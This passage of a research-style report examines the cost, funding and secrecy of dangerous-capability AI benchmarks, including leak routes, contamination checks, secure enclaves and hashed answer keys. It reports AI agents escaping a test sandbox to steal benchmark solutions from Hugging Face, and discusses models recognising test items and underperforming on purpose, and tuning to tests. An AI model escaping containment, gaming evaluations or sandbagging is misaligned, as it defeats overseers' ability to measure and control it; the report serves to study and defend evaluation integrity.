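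The formula for an item's value suits a leaderboard better than a dangerous-capability evaluation. A leaderboard has to distinguish the best models from one another, so its items should get harder as those models improve. A developer deciding on safeguards wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the best items are close to that threshold in difficulty, and the threshold may stay the same as models improve. Once models have clearly passed it, harder items about the same ability add little to the decision. Costs then rise mainly when developers add higher thresholds, as Anthropic did with CB-2, or need to know how far a model has exceeded one.

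The model also gives odd results for test length. If every item has a weight of 1, doubling the number of equally good items doubles *B* and cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, whereas averaging over twice as many independent items would only halve it. If the weights instead add up to 1, doubling the number of items has no effect. The model is useful for thinking about why items lose value, but a custodian can't use it to decide how many to buy.

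The cost assumption is harder to test. Esposito and Zhang support it with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. These professionals earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour for AI training and evaluation work than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50% in the top quarter by task difficulty and credential scarcity, and close to zero for routine tasks. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

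The data come from micro1, a company that recruits such professionals and sells their work for AI training and evaluation. Esposito is its chief economist, according to micro1's page for a related paper. The company benefits if customers believe that expert judgement is scarce, so it would help to see the same result from another source. The data also do not separate out laboratory biologists, and Esposito and Zhang report premiums rather than dollar rates. Someone who normally earns $60 an hour would earn $69 to $75 with the average premium and $81 to $90 with the upper one.

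Even if taken at face value, these figures can't show whether costs accelerate, because they give only two points, the easiest and hardest quarters. On a $60 wage, for example, premiums of 10% and 38% would give $66 and $83 an hour. That difference is small compared with the 17-fold gap between the two cases in the table, most of which comes from longer hours and more rejected drafts.

Rejected drafts are a better reason for the assumption. Suppose a custodian accepts only questions that current models fail, and each draft costs $225, as in the low case. If models solve half of the sound drafts, the custodian needs two drafts for each accepted question, which costs $450. If they solve 80%, it takes five drafts and costs $1,125, and at 95% it takes 20 and costs $4,500. The cost per accepted question rises faster and faster even if pay stays the same. Writers would presumably learn to write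 harder drafts, which would slow the increase, and a custodian who also accepted some questions that models can solve would avoid much of it.

### Cheaper ways to write hard questions

Language models can draft some questions very cheaply. *FinInteract* (2026) tests whether models ask for clarification when a financial question is ambiguous, and a language model wrote its questions from company filings. The paper reports model fees of $0.31 per accepted question, or about $54 for all 173, even though only about 11% of the candidate passages led to an accepted question. These figures exclude the cost of having people check 10 to 20% of the accepted questions. At $75 an hour, a ten-minute check of one question in five would add an average of $2.50 per accepted question, about eight times the model fees.

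The same approach has produced biomedical questions. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), which evaluates a literature-search product, a language model drafted each question and its answer key from one published paper. Automatic checks removed weaker drafts, and three biomedical experts with doctorates then reviewed 180 questions. They left 125 unchanged, reworded 40, edited 14 answer keys and dropped one. The experts saw the answer key and the evidence while they reviewed, so they may have caught fewer errors than specialists who solve a question without the key.

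Neither method would produce the most valuable biosecurity questions, which test laboratory knowledge that no paper contains. A custodian would also have to run the drafting model on its own machines or send secret questions to the company that provides the model. But machine drafting could lower the cost of questions about published knowledge, and specialists could then focus on the rest.

A software test can be hard without an expert inventing the difficulty. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the evaluation organisation METR, gives an AI agent the documentation of an existing program and a copy that it can run but not read. The agent must write a new program that behaves identically. Testers check the new program against the original, and they can make the task harder by choosing a larger program. The model's assumption that harder items need better expert input therefore doesn't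 hold for at least software, and probably for parts of cybersecurity. Biology has no equivalent, because checking a new laboratory result usually means doing the experiment.

The people who build such tests are also less pessimistic about cost. On an Epoch AI podcast, Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who works on MirrorCode, agreed that tests become more expensive as AI improves, but argued that knowing what AI can do also becomes more important. If every other test were saturated, he said, the one team with a working test would have something extremely valuable, so costs and benefits "might keep pace with one another". Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, suggested judging the budget as a share of AI companies' revenue. He also pointed to GPQA, which was expensive for its time and remained useful for about two years.

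Adamczewski guessed, with little confidence, that AI roughly doubles the speed of his benchmark work. Burnham saw a smaller gain from AI for FrontierMath's set of unsolved problems, where the hard part is finding a suitable problem. Adding contributors helps, but Burnham reviews every problem, which limits how fast the set can grow. A biosecurity question bank would probably have the same limit, since its custodian wants few reviewers for security reasons.

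This reply is convincing about whether good tests will be worth the money, but it doesn't settle who will pay for them. If the social value of a test doubles while the producer still receives only a small share of it, the producer will invest more but still too little. Esposito and Zhang explain the shortfall by saying that a test is a public good, which nobody can be kept from using. That explanation needs adjusting for secret questions, because the custodian of a secret question bank can refuse access or charge for it. But nobody can charge for the protection other people get when a developer discovers a danger in time.

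### Competition for the same experts

Developers also hire specialists to write training material, such as worked solutions, scoring guides and corrections of models' answers. In *No Last Mile*, Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue that this demand won't disappear as models improve, because tasks and standards keep changing and developers will keep paying people to evaluate, audit and handle exceptions. The argument is theoretical, and it suits the business of micro1, where Ali Ansari is chief executive. If it is right, test custodians will have to match or outbid companies with far larger budgets for as long as they need new questions.

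A virologist with ten spare hours a week can choose between training work and test work. The training work may offer steadier hours and fewer restrictions. The test work may require background checks and special equipment, and the virologist can't show the result to anyone. A non-profit custodian can appeal to the virologist's sense of public duty, but it would be unwise to rely on that for a permanent supply of questions.

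Some people will write both secret test questions and training examples, which creates a conflict of interest even if they are honest. Suppose a virologist writes a secret question about why a particular cell culture fails. A month later, a data company asks the same person for 50 difficult troubleshooting examples. The virologist draws on the same experience and explains the same unusual mistake without copying the question, so a search for copied text would find nothing. A model trained on the examples may then answer the secret question correctly. Its score would reflect real knowledge of that mistake but exaggerate the model's knowledge of virology in general.

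Companies such as micro1 supply experts for both kinds of work, so a writer can receive both assignments through the same account. A custodian can ask writers to declare other AI work and can bar them from writing training material on related subjects for some time. If this restriction costs a writer ten hours of work a week at $100 an hour for six months, fair compensation would be $26,000. Spread over 50 accepted items, that would add $520 to each and raise the low-case cost by about three-quarters. A narrower restriction, limited to the topics of the writer's own items, would be cheaper and might protect nearly as well.

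### Who pays, and who owns the items

Developers pay for many question sets. OpenAI commissioned the protocols for TroubleshootingBench, and Meta built its high-risk biology sets with outside experts. The developer gets questions that match its own thresholds and can use them whenever it likes. But the company that wants to release the model then also controls the test and decides when to replace the questions. Governments can pay for more independent sets, as the UK AI Security Institute has done with its own staff and contractors.

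Philanthropic money has supported government testing too. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, invited proposals for tests of AI agents in November 2023. Money from this programme went to LAB-Bench, METR's tasks and the cybersecurity set Cybench, and the UK and US institutes used all three when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In a later call, open until April 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for harder tests of abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, and expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million over six months to two years.

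The smallest of these grants would pay for about 285 items at the low unit cost above, or 17 at the high one. The grants' time limit matters more than their size. A two-year grant can build a bank, but someone else has to pay for replacements in the third year, when leaks and better models have begun to make the questions less useful. Charging developers for access would provide regular income, but it would also make the custodian depend on the companies it tests, unless a government or an industry-wide fund collected the money.

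### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

The best-documented dispute over funding and access concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but the same kind of contract could cover questions about dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, when the leading models scored below 2% on it. The following month, OpenAI presented its o3 model with a score of just over 25%, and Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

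In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained online that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions (Fortune, 2025). The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret. The contractor wrote that most of them believed only Epoch AI would use their work (The Decoder).

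Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's model on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It had been free to tell contributors that an AI company sponsored the work, and admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

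Besiroglu had described a set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen, but according to the fuller account, Epoch AI was still completing a set of 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. A developer with the questions could hire mathematicians to solve them, so this arrangement protects only the answer key. None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but outsiders had no good way to check, and they learned about OpenAI's access only after o3's score had made headlines.

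Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It now states on the FrontierMath results page that OpenAI funded the set and has exclusive access to part of it. It also withheld more from OpenAI for the hardest tier. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 problems and their solutions to itself.

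This split made it possible to check whether access had inflated the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. Over two runs, the model solved eight problems at least once: five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen (25%) and three of the others (11%). If access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI had seen, but eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small effect.

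## How do secret questions leak?

Secret questions can leak through the people who write them, the computers that store them and the models that answer them. A developer may also learn enough about a test to train a model for it without seeing any of the questions. Most documented cases involve public tests, or tests of coding and hacking skills, so they show how leaks happen but not how often secret biology questions leak.

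### Writers and contractors

The writer of a question can leak it by accident. A virologist might use the same puzzle in a lecture, keep drafts on an unprotected home computer, or paste a draft into a chatbot to improve the wording. The chatbot's provider then has a copy and, depending on the account's settings, may train on it.

Every quality check means more people read the question. About four specialists saw a typical TroubleshootingBench question during the expert baseline. Its writer, another specialist who checked it and at least one member of OpenAI's staff had already seen it, so about seven people had read the question before any model attempted it.

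A contractor that recruits experts may keep draft questions on its own systems. If it also sells training data to developers, it could misfile a folder and send a developer test questions along with ordinary training examples. The custodian might never find out, because the developer's staff would have no reason to recognise the questions.

### Storage and hosting

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private test material. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents ran on its models, which it was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The models escaped their isolated test environment, identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the solutions, and took solutions from its production database.

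The extent of the loss became clearer in stages. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" while the company was still checking for harm to customers. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, in which the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym, another cybersecurity test. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face softened its initial wording about answer keys on 30 July. OpenAI's technical report confirms that the agents copied private benchmark files and dataset rows and put some of this material in public repositories.

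So private test data did leak, although nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that it included a biological or chemical test set. A custodian who marks a dataset "private" on a hosting service still depends on that service's security to keep the questions secret.

### Transmission and logs

When a model runs on its developer's servers, outside testers have to send their questions there. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, usually either the developer hands over its model or the testers risk disclosing the test to the developer. OpenMined builds software meant to avoid both.

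How much the developer learns depends partly on who scores the answers. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, its staff sent questions to OpenAI's model but could keep the answer keys private. Reflection AI ran SecureBio's question sets on its own systems, so it needed the keys too.

Withholding the answer keys from a developer gives only limited protection, because the developer's logs may contain the model's answers as well as the questions. If a strong model gives the same answer in four runs out of five, that answer is a reasonable guess at the correct answer.

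Automatic grading creates further copies. If another company hosts the grader, that company receives the question, the answer and the scoring guide together.

Transcripts of an agent's work can reveal even more, since they may include the files it opened and the commands it ran. After the July break-in, Hugging Face recovered agent logs from an outside server. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face's investigators could match the agents' actions to answers submitted in OpenAI's internal evaluation.

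### Repeated testing

A developer can tune a model towards a test even if the developer sees only the scores. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a model on the same 100 questions, and each version would correctly answer half of all such questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the results are independent, the highest-scoring version will score about nine points too high on average, and the lowest-scoring about nine points too low. Real versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

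The developer may prefer the model version that scores lowest on a dangerous-capability test. It could also learn which training steps lower the score and adopt them, even if those steps leave the dangerous ability intact.

Some coding agents do much worse when testers slightly change a familiar task, and these drops are the clearest published signs of tuning. The results, described below, could also come from training on similar tasks rather than tuning through repeated scores.

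### Published examples and public sources

Custodians often publish a few sample questions to explain a test. They have to stop counting those questions towards the score, and the samples show developers enough of the style and format to commission similar training examples. A secret question is also poorly protected if its answer comes from a public source.

SWE-bench Verified shows how much models can learn from public sources. Its 500 public programming tasks are based on problems reported in open-source projects, and the programmers' original fixes serve as reference solutions. Hidden tests check whether a model's fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

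One reason was faulty tasks. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any problem that an engineer flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation, such as a function name that the task never mentioned.
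- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task had not asked for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The true share may be higher, because the audit left out the other 362 problems.

The other reason was contamination, which OpenAI tested for by having GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received each task's identification number, description, reference fix and tests, and had 15 turns to try different prompts. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and staff then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

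All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. OpenAI didn't estimate what share of the 500 tasks the models had memorised, so the audit shows that contamination occurred but not how much it raised the scores.

Contamination can also hide faulty questions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed it had information about the parameter from a later software release.

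OpenAI recommended a different set, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, so moving to a less contaminated set had not solved the problem of faulty tasks. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task, and they identified 249 faulty tasks among the 731 in the public part.

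### Paraphrases in training data

In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, an open language model, and disclosed its training data. Outsiders then found reworded GPQA questions there. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) summarises the consortium's explanation, which appears in version 3.0 of its technical report.

The developers had meant to include only paraphrased practice questions from 25 standard tests, to teach the model the formats. GPQA has no practice questions, but Hugging Face labels the whole test "train" by default. The consortium's software selected material by that label, so reworded test questions entered the training data in English and machine-translated German.

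Nobody noticed during training. The model's GPQA score rose from 32.3 to 43.4, in line with its progress on other tests. Some of that 11-point gain may be real, but the scores don't show how much. When the consortium removed GPQA from its results, the ranking of the models it compared stayed the same. A separate evaluation by one of its partners, using withheld questions, supported the model's other results.

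This leak was found because the training data was public. Leading developers don't publish theirs, so if similar software reworded a secret biology question inside one of those companies, outsiders could not find the leak by reading the data.

### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can look up an answer during the test, even if its training data is clean. Testers therefore often restrict the network, but the Hugging Face break-in shows that a capable model may get around the restriction. OpenAI had limited the models' network access to installing software packages, and had turned off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full hacking ability.

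Stolen solutions would inflate a model's ExploitGym score, but the theft was itself strong evidence of hacking ability. Stealing answers to a biology test would be no evidence that the model knows biology, so evaluators would have to discard the affected answers and retest it with different questions.

### The harm a leak can do

The most familiar harm is an inflated score. If a share *L* of the items has leaked and the model answers all of them correctly, its expected score is

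*S* = *L* + (1 − *L*)*p*

where *p* is the share of items it would answer correctly without the leak. A model with a true score of 50% would get 60% if a fifth of the items had leaked. If the custodian knows which items leaked, it can remove them and recalculate the score.

A leak can also let a developer that recognises the questions lower the score deliberately, by training its model to refuse them or answer them wrongly. The model might also recognise the test and give worse answers than it could. Keeping the answer key secret prevents neither, because neither requires it. If the model in the example failed every leaked item, its score would fall to 40%. Evaluators could easily mistake the low score for ordinary weakness or excessive caution.

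The answer key may also contain hazardous knowledge. ExploitGym, as Willison (2026) describes it, tests whether a model can turn a reported vulnerability into an exploit, so a solution may be a working attack. Some biology scoring guides carry a similar risk. Replacing a leaked question can restore the test, but it can't make the hazardous knowledge secret again. Even a notice that names the leaked question could lead people to it.

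### Marker strings and searches of training data

A custodian can put a long random string, often called a *canary string*, in every file that contains test questions. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove those files. If a finished model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on some document that contained the string.

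OpenAI recommends filtering strictly by canary strings and password-protecting test files that custodians post online. But someone who copies a single question into an email will probably leave the string behind, as will software that paraphrases the question. A model may also learn a question without memorising the string, or learn the string from a page that quotes it without any questions.

Developers can also search their training data for the questions themselves. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, describes two such searches for maths and science tests. The first looked for every eight-word phrase from the test questions. The second used software to find passages with similar meaning, and people checked the closest matches by hand. *Rufus-Air* concludes that large-scale contamination is very unlikely, but that these checks cannot rule out every leak.

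Phrase matching misses most paraphrases, and searching by meaning catches only some of them. Secret questions are even harder to check for, because usually only the developer can search its training data, and it would need the questions to do so.

### Twin tests

A *twin test* is a newly written set of questions that matches an existing set in subject, format and difficulty but has different answers. A twin of the sourdough question might describe a starter that never rose and a dough that fermented for long enough in a warm kitchen. The inactive starter would now be the cause, so a model that had memorised "A and C" would get the new question wrong.

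*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated this kind of comparison for coding agents. A test called MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from another test, DeepSWE, and updates the solutions and automatic checks to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 75.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% of attempts at the changed ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are equivalent to about 12 and 14 of the 89 tasks.

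Memorisation or tuning could explain these drops, but the changed tasks may also be harder. A model that had never trained on the original tasks would be a useful control. If its score also fell on the changed tasks, difficulty would explain at least part of the drops.

Twin tests miss training that improves performance on both versions, such as practice on thousands of similar questions. They can also miss training on paraphrased questions if the twin differs from the original only in wording. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) reworded 1,319 school maths problems but kept every number and final answer, to simulate contamination that a model can't exploit directly through word-for-word recall. A model that had learned the answers from such paraphrases might do equally well on the original and on another rewording, so the twin has to change the facts as well as the wording.

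### Comparing old and new questions

A custodian who adds new questions regularly can compare a model's scores on old and new ones. A leak should raise the score mainly on the older questions, since more people and computers have handled them. If a model recognises questions and fails them on purpose, its score on the older ones should be lower, so the custodian should look for gaps in both directions.

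This comparison is weak when the sets are small. With 100 old and 100 new questions, and scores near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so a leak that added ten points could easily go unnoticed. The custodian would need about 400 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is more than SecureBio has in any of its sets.

A model may also score lower on the new questions because they are harder. Testing older models on both groups helps to check this, provided those models had no access to the leaked items. The comparison still can't detect a leak that affects old and new questions equally, as might happen if someone copied the whole bank.

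### Probes for memorised text

Testers can also try to make a model recite the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did this with four *base models*, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The testers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, including any answer options and the reference answer.

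The table shows the share of questions leaked on three of the 20 tests, and the average score on all 20 before and after the testers marked every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval (coding) | GSM8K (school maths) | GPQA | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
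| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced about 155 of GPQA's 448 questions with their answers. It had the highest average of the four models before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some leaked questions without help. Without leaks, its score would probably fall between the two averages, unless the probe missed many leaks.

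The probe requires an exact match, so it would miss reworded questions like those in the Soofi S data. A model may also have learned an answer without being able to recite the question, and a model trained as an assistant may not continue a text in this way. The probe can also raise false alarms. All four models appeared to leak 13 to 14% of WinoGrande, a language test made of near-identical pairs of sentences, where a model can produce one sentence from the other.

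Other probes look for subtler signs of a leak. One called CoDeC flags a question if seeing other examples from the same test makes the model less confident about it. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), CoDeC flagged between 21.2% and 78.1% of GSM8K questions across four small models, and none in a version with redefined arithmetic operations.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* treats the zero as confirmation that the models had memorised the original text. The zero is weaker evidence than that, because the examples may also have taught the models the new operations, which would make them more confident whether or not they had memorised the text.

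*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also looked for cases where agents produced grading rules that nobody had given them. One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, but the instructions didn't specify the vocal ranges. When the testers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests checked. Across 63 tasks, the model's output while solving them included possible hidden rules on nine, compared with one for its predecessor. A language model judged these cases, and some of the rules may be guessable. Vocal ranges for choral writing, for example, are standard textbook material.

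Probing a model for leaked questions can itself leak them. OpenAI's method gave the questioning model the reference solution to every task, and each prompt to a hosted model exposes part of the test to its provider. A custodian can limit the damage by probing only with non-hazardous questions that it already plans to retire. These are often the oldest and most exposed questions, so finding no sign of a leak would be mildly reassuring about the rest.

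## Can a model be tested without its developer seeing the questions?

Yes, but testers have so far done this only with a small model. In August 2026, two outside organisations tested a private Google model without showing Google their prompts or receiving a copy of the model. In most tests of private models, one side still has to trust the other, because either the tester sends the questions to the developer's servers or the developer hands over the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

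Developers have good reasons not to give testers a model's weights. The weights are expensive to produce, and testers often want a version without safeguards, which would do the most harm if someone stole it. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside tester that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to keep a benchmark secret. The problem doesn't arise with open-weight models, which testers can run on their own machines.

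### Contracts and promises not to log

Usually the tester sends the questions to the developer, who signs a confidentiality agreement and promises not to log them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says such arrangements have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential.

A tester can read the contract and ask which of the developer's systems store prompts, but can't inspect the servers to confirm that no copy remains. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to keep no record of their prompts. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, found it unclear whether developers apply this to outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify it. A leak may show up as a suspicious score on a later model, but it could also leave the score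 looking normal.

The promise also conflicts with the developer's wish to supervise the test. A developer that lets outsiders probe a model for dangerous knowledge may want to check that they stay within agreed limits, and the easiest way is to read their prompts. Developers mostly allow outside testing voluntarily, so a tester who insists on stricter terms may lose access.

The custodians of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, dealt with this by dividing their secret questions. They tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept the fully private set off the company's servers. A biosecurity custodian could do the same, but it would then never test the most capable models on its best-protected questions.

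A neutral third party could hold both the model and the questions, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest. Both sides would have to trust it, and it would add another place where the questions could leak. A secure enclave does a similar job with hardware.

### How a secure enclave works

A *secure enclave* is protected hardware in which programs can use data that the machine's owner can't read. The processor encrypts all of the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. An engineer at the cloud company who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

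Encryption isn't enough on its own, because a program inside the enclave could still send the questions out. The tester therefore needs proof of which software the enclave is running. *Remote attestation* provides it:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
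2. As the enclave starts, it computes a *hash* of each layer of software. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different string.
3. The tester sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns a signed report containing that number, the hashes and a newly created encryption key. The random number shows that the report is new and not a copy of an old one.
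4. The tester compares the hashes with those of software that the tester, or someone the tester trusts, has inspected. If the software is open source and always builds into an identical file, anyone can calculate the expected hashes.
5. If everything matches, the tester encrypts the questions with the enclave's key and sends them. Only that enclave can decrypt them.

Attestation covers only what the enclave has hashed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an audit of a service that runs AI features on private messages inside enclaves, advises developers never to trust unhashed data. If a settings file isn't hashed, for example, someone could edit it to change how approved software behaves without changing the attestation report.

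To test a model, the tester and the developer first check the same enclave. The developer then sends it the weights, and the tester sends it the questions. Each side also supplies code, some of which may be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose that each side show the other most of its code and hide the sensitive parts. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The code runs only after both sides approve it.

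### The 2026 pilot

Google announced the pilot on 27 August 2026. The pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor in Google's cloud. OpenMined's PySyft software handled the uploads and approvals.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the first test. It used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects including cyberattacks, self-harm, violent crime, and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and graded them using its own staff. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined reports that Google could not see the prompts or responses,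 and that the testers could not see the model's weights.

Both tests mainly measured what the model was willing to say, not its expert knowledge. The same procedure should work for written virology questions. It would be harder to use for AI agents that need the internet. The enclave is secure partly because its software can't send messages out, so the testers would have to put every tool the agent needs inside it.

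Trask and colleagues published no scores or dollar costs. They put the extra computing at under 5%, citing a 2023 article from Nvidia, which makes the chip. Older enclaves without graphics processors are much more expensive to use. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran a small Llama model in an Amazon enclave for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The same work cost $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. They expected an enclave with a graphics processor to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times the ordinary cost, which is still far more than the 5% Trask and colleagues cited.

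Even the Amazon price is low compared with the cost of writing the questions. If a model answered each of 300 questions five times, at 1,000 tokens per answer, the run would cost $87. A larger model or an agent that works for hours would cost more.

The main obstacle in the pilot was the time the partners needed to negotiate legal agreements and review code. People's time was also the main difficulty in a smaller 2024 trial, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. OpenMined and staff from Anthropic and the UK institute tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that went to moving the data and running the model. Because the model and data were already public, the trial showed that the procedure worked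 but not that the organisations would trust it with real questions and a private model.

### What the testers still had to trust

An enclave should keep its data secret unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude to break it, or someone finds a flaw in the design. In the pilot, Google was both the model's developer and the cloud company, and it also provided the services that signed and verified the attestation report.

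The testers couldn't fully check the software either. Google judged it too much work to rebuild the model using only open-source components, so some of the code remained closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy because each build includes a private signing key.

The pilot therefore protected the prompts much better against accidents than against deliberate deception by Google. That is still an improvement, because an ordinary server can log a prompt accidentally. Using another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did with Microsoft's, would strengthen the protection. But Google would then have to put its weights on a competitor's machines and trust the same technology to protect them.

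Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves, for instance by manipulating how the processor addresses its memory. Manufacturers can fix such flaws, but a fix can't protect questions that have already leaked. Schnabl and colleagues note that running a test on several manufacturers' enclaves makes the score more trustworthy but the questions less safe, because a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose them.

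Model size is another limit. The H100 in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s for its weights alone. Trask and colleagues plan to link many processors through encrypted connections. Until someone does this, the largest models, for which dangerous-capability tests matter most, cannot be tested this way.

### Publishing hashed answers

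*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a cheaper method that needs no special hardware. The custodian publishes the questions but replaces each answer with its hash. Developers can then check their models' answers without receiving a list of the correct ones.

Suppose the question is "Which enzyme in flour splits maltose off the ends of starch chains?" and the answer is "beta-amylase". The custodian joins the question and answer into one text, hashes it, and publishes the question with the resulting string. A developer then hashes the question joined with its model's answer. If the model answered "beta-amylase", the two strings match. If it answered "alpha-amylase", the strings are completely different, and the developer learns only that the answer was wrong. Including the question in the hashed text stops an attacker from hashing a list of likely answers once and checking those hashes against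 every published string.

The experts hash their own answers, so even the custodian never reads them. Other experts then answer the same questions and hash their answers. The custodian keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match.

Anyone can recover a short answer by hashing every possibility until one matches. Bricman therefore recommends a deliberately slow hash function, set to allow about one guess a minute on one core of a consumer processor. The table shows how long a complete search would take at that speed.

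| Type of answer | Possible answers | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes |
| Select-all, four statements | 15 | 15 minutes |
| Select-all, ten statements | 1,023 | 17 hours |
| A name from a list of 10,000 | 10,000 | 7 days |

Even if all 279 select-all questions in SecureBio's second virology set had ten statements, someone with 100 cores could recover the whole answer key in about two days.

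A language model can speed up the search by suggesting which answers to try first. If the right name is usually among the model's first 50 guesses, a search that would take a week for all 10,000 names usually takes less than an hour. The hashes therefore offer less protection as models improve, and nobody can withdraw them once they are public.

Open-ended answers are hard to check by hashing because two correct answers almost never use exactly the same words. Even in the simple example, a model that wrote "β-amylase" would be right but wouldn't match. Hashing also can't give partial credit for a good explanation. It suits only questions with a single, obscure answer in a standard form, such as the official name of a chemical, and much of the laboratory troubleshooting knowledge that testers care about has no such form.

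Hashing also leaves the questions visible. A developer can hire specialists to answer them and train the model on those answers. The questions may also help an attacker by showing which topics experts worry about. Bricman cites a report on al-Qaeda's files, according to which the group took up biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said how simple they were to make. The custodian could hide the important questions among decoys, but the score would then be less informative. If only one question in ten mattered, a model could score 90% and still get all the important ones wrong.

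Finally, a developer that runs the test alone can misreport the result, and Bricman's method can't detect this. The method is most useful to a developer that wants an accurate result for its own model but shouldn't hold a hazardous answer key.

### Leaks that remain

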